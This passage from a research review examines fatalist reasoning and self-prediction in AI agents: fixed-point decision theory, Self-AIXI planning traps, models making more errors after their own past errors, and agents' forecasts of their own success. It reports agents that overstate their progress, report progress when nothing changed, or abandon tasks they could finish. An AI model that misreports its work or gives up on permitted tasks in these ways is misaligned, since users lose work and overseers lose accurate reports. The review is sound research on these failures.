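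This agent has two stable forecasts only because it decides whether to continue based on its overall credence in success, which is the mistake behind fatalist inference. An agent that compared its chance of success if it continues (0.6) with its chance if it stops (0) would always continue, whatever its overall credence, and 0.6 would be the only accurate forecast.

Confidence can also affect ability more directly. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, an online post, gives the example that people who think they are competent work at improving, while people who think they are incompetent don't bother and get worse. The post suggests choosing whichever belief is most productive, since you will end up believing it anyway. A commenter objects that a person can be more like two agents, one that makes plans and one that likes lying in bed. Accurately predicting that you will stay in bed doesn't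 get you up. The objection seems right, because choosing a hopeful belief helps only if what you do depends on it.

Abram Demski's essay *FixDT* turns the idea into "fixed-point decision theory". An agent starts with a map from each forecast it could hold to what would happen if it held that forecast. It must settle on a fixed point of the map, so that holding the forecast doesn't make it wrong. If there are several fixed points, it must choose the one with the best expected result.

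In the coding example, continuing is worth 50 on average, so settling on a forecast of 0 is worth nothing, 0.15 is worth 0.25 × 50 = 12.5, and 0.60 is worth 50. FixDT therefore chooses 0.60. It only lets the agent choose among accurate forecasts, so it rules out 0.95, which would also keep the agent working, because the true chance would still be 0.60.

Some maps have no fixed point. For example, if an event is certain to happen when you give it a probability below one half, and certain not to happen otherwise, no forecast can match the event's actual probability. Demski avoids this by requiring the map to be continuous, with no sudden jumps, which guarantees at least one fixed point under standard conditions.

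Demski also considers letting forecasts replace decisions. Engineers could wire a robot's motor to start when the robot expects it to start, so the robot would act by settling on a forecast. In the five-and-ten problem, "I will take the ten and get ten dollars" and "I will take the five and get five dollars" would both be fixed points, and the robot would choose the first. It would never have to evaluate an option it was certain it wouldn't take.

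### Can the agent learn which forecasts it could make true?

FixDT works only if the agent's map is right, and Demski doubts that an agent could learn the right one. The agent sees what happens under the forecast it settles on, but not what would have happened under the others.

Suppose the coding agent gives equal weight to the true map and to a false one that halves every forecast. At a forecast of 0.60, the true map returns 0.60 and the false one returns 0.30, for an average of 0.45. So 0.60 no longer looks like a fixed point, and with these figures only 0 does. The agent settles on 0, stops work and fails, as both maps predicted. None of the false map's predictions turned out wrong, so the agent has no reason to trust that map less, even though including it ruled out the better forecast.

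Demski thinks an agent may be able to learn the stable fixed points, because a forecast near one leads to a result even nearer to it. But the stable fixed points may be terrible even when there are excellent unstable ones. Demski offers these as reasons for pessimism about FixDT, not proof that it can't work.

Making forecasts deliberately optimistic may not help, because people who notice the bias can correct for it. Demski imagines a news network whose reports of likely bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are about 5% more bank runs than the network forecast, so its honest reporters keep raising their numbers. The executives tell them to report 10% fewer than they expect, but then the numbers are no longer honest forecasts, and viewers who notice can add the 10% back. Developers who gave an agent inflated estimates of its chances would run the same risk if the agent could compare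 the estimates with its results.

### Agents that learn to predict themselves

Other researchers have studied self-prediction in agents that learn from experience. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans the best course of action over an unlimited future.

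AIXI doesn't predict its own actions, but Self-AIXI, a version introduced by Catt and colleagues in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Self-AIXI has a self-model, which is a set of hypotheses about which policy, or rule for choosing actions, it is following. It updates these hypotheses by observing its own actions. It chooses the action that would lead to the best results if it afterwards behaved as its self-model predicts. At first, this in effect means planning one step ahead. Once its self-model has learned this, adding another step gives it two steps of planning, and so on.

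Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI, but they had to make strong assumptions. One is that the agent's real policy is among its hypotheses, which researchers call having a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange because the policy depends on the hypotheses, so adding the policy to the hypotheses can change the policy. Meulemans and colleagues address this problem with reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about how programs will behave, including programs that consult the same device. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also uses reflective oracles to address it.

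Another assumption is roughly that when Self-AIXI departs from its usual behaviour, its self-model doesn't become a much worse guide to the best it could do. Catt and colleagues expected this to hold in all reasonable cases, but Meulemans and colleagues proved otherwise with a counterexample. In it, Self-AIXI has a grain of truth but never learns to plan optimally, because it is too pessimistic about what it would do later. The same can happen to any agent of this kind that looks a fixed number of steps ahead.

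A simpler example shows how such a trap works. A job has two steps. The first gives a reward of −10 and the second a reward of 100. An agent that plans one step ahead predicts that if it took the first step, it would have only a 5% chance of taking the second. It values starting at 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, so it never starts. If it did take the first step, it would see that the second had a reward of 100, and take it. Its forecast is badly wrong, but because it never starts, it never observes anything that contradicts the forecast. An agent that planned two steps ahead would do this job, but a three-step job could trap it in the same way.

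Of these formal results, this one comes closest to describing a fatalistic AI agent. The planner at the start of the report refused to begin a repair because it correctly predicted that it would give up halfway, whereas this agent refuses to begin even though it would have finished.

Meulemans and colleagues also designed agents that predict themselves, using hypotheses about whole "universes" that contain both the agent and its surroundings. They proved that if the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions become accurate, including those about its own actions. They require the agent to give every possible history a nonzero probability, which avoids dividing by zero.

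Some of these universes are deterministic, but the agent doesn't conclude that its choice makes no difference. For each action, it rules out the universes in which it does something else, and it picks the action that leaves the best ones. It therefore chooses using the probability of a good outcome given each action, which the lazy reasoner fails to do. One version plans its whole future and ignores its self-model when choosing, much as Levi and Joyce recommend. An overly pessimistic self-model can't trap that version, and it can't permanently trap one that looks further ahead as time goes on.

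These agents can still be wrong about the world. An agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never find out otherwise. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any fixed pattern of behaviour in any environment, some set of beliefs would make that behaviour look best and fit everything the agent observed. This holds even for an agent that always gives up. They did not show that such beliefs are likely.

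Exploration can free an agent from these traps. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) criticise the assumptions in Catt and colleagues' proof as ad hoc, and show that if Self-AIXI sometimes acts at random and has a grain of truth, it will eventually come as close to optimal behaviour as its designers choose. In the two-step job, a single random start would be enough for the agent to discover that it does finish.

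But random exploration can take a very long time to find a reward. Suppose a job has twenty steps and gives a reward only at the end, and an agent that plans one step ahead expects to quit at every stage. It would have to take the first nineteen steps at random before it could see the reward. If it had a 1% chance of taking each step, it would get that far about once in 10^38 attempts. For long tasks, it would make more sense to explore by occasionally committing to a whole attempt.

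These theorems are all about idealised agents. The agent in the five-and-ten problem needs access to its own source code and a very long time to search for proofs, whereas a language model doesn't choose its words by proving things about itself. The self-predicting agents consider every computable universe and update their beliefs perfectly, and many of them rely on oracles that no computer can fully implement. Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance to language models, which can also use one model to predict both their own actions and what they will observe. This resemblance is a good reason to look for similar traps in real agents, but it isn't evidence that they fall into them.

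## Do language models treat their own record as a sign of what comes next?

A language model can keep failing without ever writing that failure is inevitable. Its training data includes many records of work going badly, such as forum threads in which every attempted fix breaks something else. Mistakes in these records tend to come in runs, because a confused author usually stays confused. The model therefore learns to predict more mistakes after mistakes. An agent acts on the text its model predicts, so earlier mistakes in its record can lead it to make more.

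### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, worked out what can go wrong when a predictor starts to act. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

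The model predicts the expert well. Once the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly assign probability 1 to the prize being there. But suppose the model takes the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. In its records, whoever opened a box found the prize, so it assigns probability 1 to winning whichever box it opens, although its real chance is one half.

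The mistake is to treat its own action as an observation. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused the choice. The location had no influence on the model's choice, so that choice is no evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues say that an agent should treat its own actions as interventions, which means as things set from outside the process it is modelling. They write an intervention as do(a). If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, the two ways of updating are as follows (∝ means "is proportional to"):

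- Conditioning on the action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening drops P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have acted this way if θ were true, and keeps P(o | θ, a), the probability of the result given θ and the action. So an agent can learn about θ from the results of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

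Seeing the results doesn't always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also tried five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model picks machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats that choice as evidence, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3, rather than any particular other machine, is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so the odds double overall even though the machine paid nothing. If the model treats the choice as an intervention, only the loss counts, and the odds fall to a third of what they were.

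Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, the model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it picked machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. With interventions, the model had mostly moved to the best machine by the last five rounds in all three runs.

### Three errors in a row

The box makes the model too optimistic because the expert in its records always wins. Records of failure can make a model too pessimistic in the same way. Suppose a model has learned from competent runs, which have errors in 5% of their steps, and failing runs, which have errors in 50%. Competent runs are nine times as common. Before the first step, the chance of an error is

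0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095.

Each error is ten times as likely in a failing run, so it multiplies the odds of a failing run by ten.

| Errors in a row so far | Probability that this is a failing run | Probability that the next step is an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.095 |
| 1 | 53% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.50 |

A correct step is only 1.9 times as likely in a competent run (0.95/0.5), so it would take eleven correct steps in a row to offset the evidence from the three errors.

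This is sound reasoning for someone reading another author's log. Whether it is sound for the agent depends on what caused the errors. Suppose the coding agent's last three repairs failed because the payment library behaves in a way its manual doesn't mention. The library will behave the same way next time, so the agent is right to expect more trouble. The failed tests are results of the agent's earlier actions, and they remain evidence when it intervenes.

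Language models often pick their words partly at random, so a model could land on a bad option three times in a row by chance. These slips wouldn't be evidence of carelessness, as they would be in a human's log, because the model takes the next step with the same abilities as before. If it treated the slips as interventions, its chance of another error would stay at 0.095.

An agent that is unsure of its own ability can also learn about it from its errors. But a weak chess player who expects to blunder still looks for the best move. A model that acts by sampling from its own forecast can't do the same, because the more likely it predicts an error to be, the more likely it is to make one. Joyce's fallacy is then part of how the model acts, even if the model never reasons that way.

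The harm depends on where the errors come from. If a model drew every step from the forecasts in the table, one run in ten would become a failing run, the same share as in its training records. Its average error rate would still be 9.5%, but the errors would be bunched together. The harm is greater when errors have another source, such as a weakness at arithmetic, because the model would also treat those errors as signs of a failing run and make more errors as a result.

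### Expecting to play badly later

The hidden fact can also be who is acting. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a three-round game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Every other sequence loses.

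A model learns from players who choose at random, and then has to play as a winner would. Among the random players who won, twice as many started with a heart as with a diamond, because most of those who started with a diamond didn't follow it with two more. So the model starts with a diamond only a third of the time, though when it does, it always plays two more, since no other continuation wins. It usually avoids the best plan because other players would have failed to finish it, much like the agent in the two-step job that never started because it wrongly predicted that it would quit.

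Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining such a model on its own actions removes the problem in the limit. In the card game, the share of diamond openings rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Their experiments with small models in simple games agreed with the theory. Developers also train current agents on their own attempts, which gives some reason to expect a weaker tendency in those agents than in a pure text predictor.

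### Measuring the effect of past errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-controlled evidence on whether real models behave like the predictor in the table. It tests whether models can carry out a long task when they already have the plan and all the knowledge they need. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

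Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time when it answered without reasoning first. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would complete about 69 turns before its chance of a perfect record fell below half. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a small constant error rate could not explain the result.

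The decline might have come only from having more text in the context window. To separate this from the effect of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors did not automatically make later answers wrong.

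Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

Larger models were much more accurate over long histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this decline comes from the ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model that is better at picking up patterns in text may also pick up a pattern of mistakes more readily.

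Training models to reason before answering made the biggest difference. Qwen3 models trained this way kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct answers may weaken a model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. They also suggest that the models may have approached each turn afresh, because they no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. When ordinary models were asked to reason step by step, their accuracy still fell as the errors increased.

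Sinha and colleagues also tried other remedies:

- Telling models to check their earlier work helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner. It hardly helped the reasoning models, which sometimes made mistakes while checking.
- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably. This suits a running total, where only the last figure matters, but not a job that depends on something from fifty steps ago.
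- Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

This fits the three-errors calculation well. Turn 100 was as easy as turn 1, and the artificial errors carried no information about its difficulty, so the models had no good reason to do worse. But they may not have inferred that the run was failing. A history full of wrong totals might instead have made them less sure what the task was, since a prompt's examples normally show what the user wants.

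Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that need research and tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resemble it. These figures are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether an earlier error caused a later one or merely came before it. An agent might repeat a failed search because the first failure influenced it, or because the shop doesn't stock the item. They recommend saving the agent's environment partway through a task, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting it continue. The running-total experiment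 changed the history, but the model had no environment to act on.

### Getting stuck on an early idea

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in longer and more open tasks. Agents had to discover hidden rules, such as how an alien organism with three sets of genes passes on its traits. The longest runs averaged over 400 tool calls. Luo and colleagues blame many failures on "in-context locking", in which an agent keeps to an early pattern when it should try something else. As errors built up during a run, the models' choice of words also became more predictable, apart from a slight reversal near the end.

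In-context locking resembles the behavior of the imitator that picked machine 3 nineteen times. But the evidence for it comes from reading completed runs, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection applies too. An agent's wording could also become more predictable because it had found the right rule and had less reason to vary what it wrote.

### Do newer models still do it?

Several later experiments suggest that past errors still affect newer models. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on spatial problems. When the conversation already contained wrong answers presented as the model's own, accuracy fell by an average of 37%. It fell by 36% on coding problems after five such turns. In a separate multiple-choice test of three small models, accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24% to 62% after five.

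This effect differs somewhat from the one Sinha and colleagues measured, because the planted answers were answers to the same question. After seven small models had seen five planted errors on a set of hard science questions, between 65% and 94% of their wrong answers matched the planted one. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. This looks more like copying an answer than continuing a run of failures. Copying doesn't explain the running-total result as easily, because the correct total changed from turn to turn.

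The same difference may explain why a limited amount of reasoning did not protect Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can ignore its old totals when working on a new sum, but when it has apparently answered the same question five times without complaint from the user, that record is some evidence that the answer was acceptable.

A model's earlier answers also affect its answers to different questions, and *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) traces how. In models trained only to continue text, and in the smallest ones trained to follow instructions, ten attention heads (the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier in the text) accounted for the whole effect. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for only 28% to 40% of it, so switching off a few heads would probably not remove it.

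Models distinguish their own words from other sources', but not in the way Ortega and colleagues recommend. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed the same wrong claim either in the model's own earlier reasoning or in a message from another source, such as the user. Models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claim explicitly when it came from another source, and the difference was statistically significant in 10 of 12 settings. An agent that treated its own words as interventions would give them no special weight as evidence, but these models were less likely to challenge a claim when it was their own.

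Training can weaken the effect. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted errors and rewarded them for answering correctly anyway. When the test conversations contained false answers attributed to the model itself, these models did 43% better on average than models with the usual reward training. But they did not reliably get better at correcting mistakes over several live attempts, which is closer to what an agent has to do.

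### When the record is worth keeping

If past errors cause new ones, deleting them may help, but keeping no history at all can create another problem. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the full strategy for two puzzles and asked for every move. In one version, a fresh copy of the model made each move and saw only the current board. This usually worked better than writing out the whole solution at once, but it created what Pushkin and Abbé call a "no-recovery bottleneck".

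The trouble came from a few hard moves in a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. On these moves, a model might leave out a piece when writing out a long row of identical ones. The next copy of the model received the faulty board with no sign of the mistake, so it could not repair it. Asking many copies to vote did not help when most of them made the same mistake.

Pushkin and Abbé restore a little context when copies of the model disagree about a move. The model plans eight moves ahead from the current position and from the previous one, discards plans that conflict with moves already made, and takes a vote. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers on each side, which takes 195 moves, 76% of the time with this method and never by voting on single moves.

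They also found that when GPT-5.2 got the first move of an eight-move plan right, it usually got the rest right too. This could be self-conditioning with a good effect, but they pooled plans from every stage of the puzzle, and easy moves may come next to other easy moves.

In the no-recovery bottleneck, the agent had no access to its past, so its past could not have discouraged it. The bottleneck shows that an agent can need a record of its mistakes to repair them. That record matters even more when the mistakes have changed something outside the context window. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used the method that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend. They saved 319 tasks at points where an agent had entered a wrong value, for example in a weekly meal plan. They then let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over with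 different versions of the history.

| Change to the history | Share of the next few items correct |
|---|---|
| None, apart from neutral filler | 50% |
| False record that the agent had entered the right value | 44% |
| Uninformative note added | 51% |
| Truthful note added, giving the error and the right value | 66% |

The models did worse with the false record than with the original error visible, even though the false record contained the right answer. This may be because the record indicated that the item was finished. The truthful note also differed from the false record in other ways, such as coming from the user, so honesty may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result shows why hiding old errors worked for the running total and could fail elsewhere. An old wrong total does no further harm once the model can't see it, but a wrong entry in a meal plan stays there until someone corrects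 it.

An agent can also learn from failed attempts what to try next. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models control a simulated robot in tasks with hidden traps, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns anticlockwise. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50.0% of first attempts and completed 86.7% of tasks within three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 47.5% and 82.5%. Some of that gain would come from extra tries alone, so Xie and colleagues also had each model try again with no memory of the failure. Models that kept their history did consistently better.

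This is strong evidence that a record of failure doesn't necessarily make a recent model perform worse, but it doesn't rule out self-conditioning. A stalled key reveals how the lock works, and that information could outweigh some harm from seeing the failure. Testing this would require giving recent models histories of errors that reveal nothing about the task, as Sinha and colleagues did with older models.

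### From making errors to giving up

These findings concern errors that lead to more errors, which is different from giving up. In the running-total task, the model's accuracy fell, but it had to answer on every turn, so the task couldn't show whether it would have abandoned the work as not worth continuing.

The same mechanism could make a model stop if the failing runs in its training data also tended to end early. Suppose, using invented figures, that competent runs broke off at 1% of steps and failing runs at 20%. The predictor would put the chance of breaking off at the next step at 2.9% at the start and 19.8% after three errors. A model that acted on this forecast would often quit after a few slips, without comparing the likely results of continuing and stopping. That would be a habit triggered by the record, not a fatalist inference. The experiments above don't test this idea.

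Some evidence suggests that a record can influence a model's choices as well as its accuracy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Jiayuan Liu and colleagues in which language models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Replacing nearly all of an 80-round history with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. But a cooperative history is also evidence that the other players will cooperate, so the model may have been responding sensibly to them rather than imitating itself.

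After a real mistake, agents seem to carry on rather than give up. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to judge 1,122 runs that contained a mistake. In 69.5% of them, the agent never recovered to solve the task, and in 72.6% it kept acting without correcting the mistake. In 38.5%, its reasoning never mentioned the mistake. An agent that hasn't noticed anything wrong can't be giving up out of a belief that failure is already settled.

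## How accurately do AI agents forecast their own success?

An agent will give up because failure seems settled only when it expects to fail. Researchers have asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task, and the estimates are usually much too high.

### What makes a forecast good?

Calibration means that an agent's forecasts match how often it succeeds. For example, it completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination means that it gives higher chances to the tasks it completes than to the ones it fails. An agent that completes 30% of its tasks and forecasts a 30% chance for each one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate.

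The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose an agent gave 80% and 50% to two runs that succeeded, and 60% and 30% to two that failed. The success has the higher forecast in three of the four possible pairs, all but 50% against 60%, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guesses would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Taking 20 percentage points off every forecast would change the calibration but not the AUROC, because the order would stay the same.

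A model can be badly calibrated and still be fairly good at telling which problems it is more likely to solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were badly stated or already solved. The model's average forecast for the other 87 was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its forecasts still had an AUROC of 0.714, and it settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. Testing only conjectures the model expected to settle probably exaggerates its overconfidence, because choosing problems that look easy also selects many that are harder than they look.

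### Forecasts before, during and after a task

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. It is harder for agents to forecast their own success, because they must predict the combined result of many actions.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks. Separate copies of each model estimated its chance of success before it started, at three points during the task, and after it finished.

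| Model | Before | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Only one of these averages is too low, Claude's 17% three-quarters of the way through. Forecasts fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". These drops did little to identify which runs would fail, because the average forecasts for successes and failures stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's forecasts even fell slightly further in successful runs (by 46 points) than in failed ones (by 38). Perhaps half-finished code looks bad whether or not it will eventually work, which would also explain why the forecasts rose again at the end.

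Unjustified pessimism was much rarer than unjustified optimism. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, but only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks put it below 30%. Telling the copies to look for bugs before judging the finished work lowered their average forecasts to between 47% and 62%, which was still too high.

These forecasts came from copies that weren't doing the work, and agents may forecast their own runs differently. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models for a new forecast after every action on another set of coding tasks. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. So agents don't always lose confidence as they work,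 and whether they do may depend on the model or on who makes the forecast.

Overconfidence appears in other kinds of work too. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on tasks in a computer terminal. Their average forecasts were too high by 13 to 41 percentage points. The smallest gap was for GLM-5.2 on the easier tasks, and the largest was for the small Qwen3.5-9B on the harder ones. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks.

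*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight models on simulated household tasks in which some actions failed without an error message. As the tasks went on, the models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate. But the models increasingly overestimated how much they had done, and often reported progress when nothing had changed.

### Do models act on their forecasts?

Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of nine coding contracts. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. If its chance of success is p, a model that accepts earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a risk-neutral model should accept whenever p is above one half. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them.

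The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts after failing and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate, which suggests that it had become more averse to losses. No model lowered its average forecast to 50%, even when shown a record of repeated failures.

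*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* makes a similar case about a simpler decision, whether to answer a question or abstain.

If models act on their forecasts, a wrongly pessimistic forecast could well make an agent stop. But the contract experiment gives no sign of fatalist inference. The models treated their forecast as the chance of success if they accepted, and compared accepting with declining, which a fatalist fails to do. However, the experiment made this comparison easy by stating the stakes. It also tested whether models would take on short tasks with their reasoning turned off, not whether they would abandon long ones.

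### Can an agent tell halfway through?

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied agents doing "deep research", which here meant answering difficult questions by searching the web. Five models made eight attempts at each of 646 questions, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. Li and colleagues tested several possible warning signs of failure:

- Stated confidence, a score from 0 to 100 that the agent gave at each step.
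- Token probabilities, which measure how unsure the model was about which words to write.
- Agreement between the results of several attempts, which is no use as an early warning because it requires finished attempts.

At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the signals didn't improve the predictions.

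Li and colleagues attribute this partly to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and tries another. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell steadily from 70% to 55% over its first four searches, and it switched paths twice. The fourth search led it to the correct answer, Francis Bartels. If it had given up when its confidence was lowest, it would have stopped just before finding him.

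Before an agent's last switch, its confidence was almost unrelated to whether it would get the right answer (correlation below 0.15). Five steps after the switch, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. The AUROC of one model's confidence also rose after the last switch on easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. But the steps after the last switch are also nearer the end, when the agent may already have found the answer, so its confidence would probably become more accurate even if switching had no effect.

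The wording of the question also matters. In the main experiment, agents rated how likely their next step was to turn up useful information, not how likely they were to succeed, so it is unsurprising that their ratings predicted the final answer poorly. For the same reason, the gap between their average confidence of 77% at the halfway point and their success rate of 31% isn't a straightforward case of overconfidence. Li and colleagues tried two other methods with one model, asking how likely its current path was to lead to the right answer, and saw a similar pattern. Even that differs from asking whether the agent will succeed, because the agent can change paths, so a low rating for the current path is a reason to try another rather than stop.

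The record contained some evidence of failure that the agents' confidence did not reflect. Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, check GLM-4.7's unfinished runs on BrowseComp for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches.

| Progress through the run | AUROC of the agent's confidence | AUROC of the second model's warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
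| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Confidence was more informative in a set of terminal tasks, where three models' confidence halfway through had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest that commands that change files make it harder to abandon an approach, so early confidence better predicts the result. Alternatively, the agents may have been able to tell which tasks were hard.

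### Hard task or bad run?

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can have a high AUROC without distinguishing the runs that fail from those that succeed on the same task. Suppose an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that always gives the easier task a 90% chance of success and the harder one 10% has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty runs. But it gives every attempt at the same task the same forecast, so its AUROC within either task is 0.50, no better than chance.

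An agent that stops because its run "looks lost" needs to know how the run compares with other attempts at the same task, which is very hard to tell early on. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task, early-warning systems had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 coding runs and also found an AUROC of about 0.50 within tasks after 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), although most agents in its main collection had already run tests by then. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found that reading a run's record added nothing measurable beyond knowing the task's difficulty and which model was attempting it.

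Part of the reason may be that mistakes take time to show. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs and found that the decisive error typically came after only seven steps, but visible signs of failure appeared much later. Prediction improves as a run goes on, and it is also easier for weaker agents. In one collection of 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest.

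These early-warning systems were separate programs, and an agent might have information about itself that they lack. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked for such information in the internal activity of two models during coding runs, but the average within-task AUROC was still only about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts, though mostly by teaching it which tasks are hard. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for accurate forecasts as it carried out household tasks described in text. The model became much better calibrated and recognised from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it didn't clearly improve at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. In a set of text games, it did improve at making this distinction early in the run.

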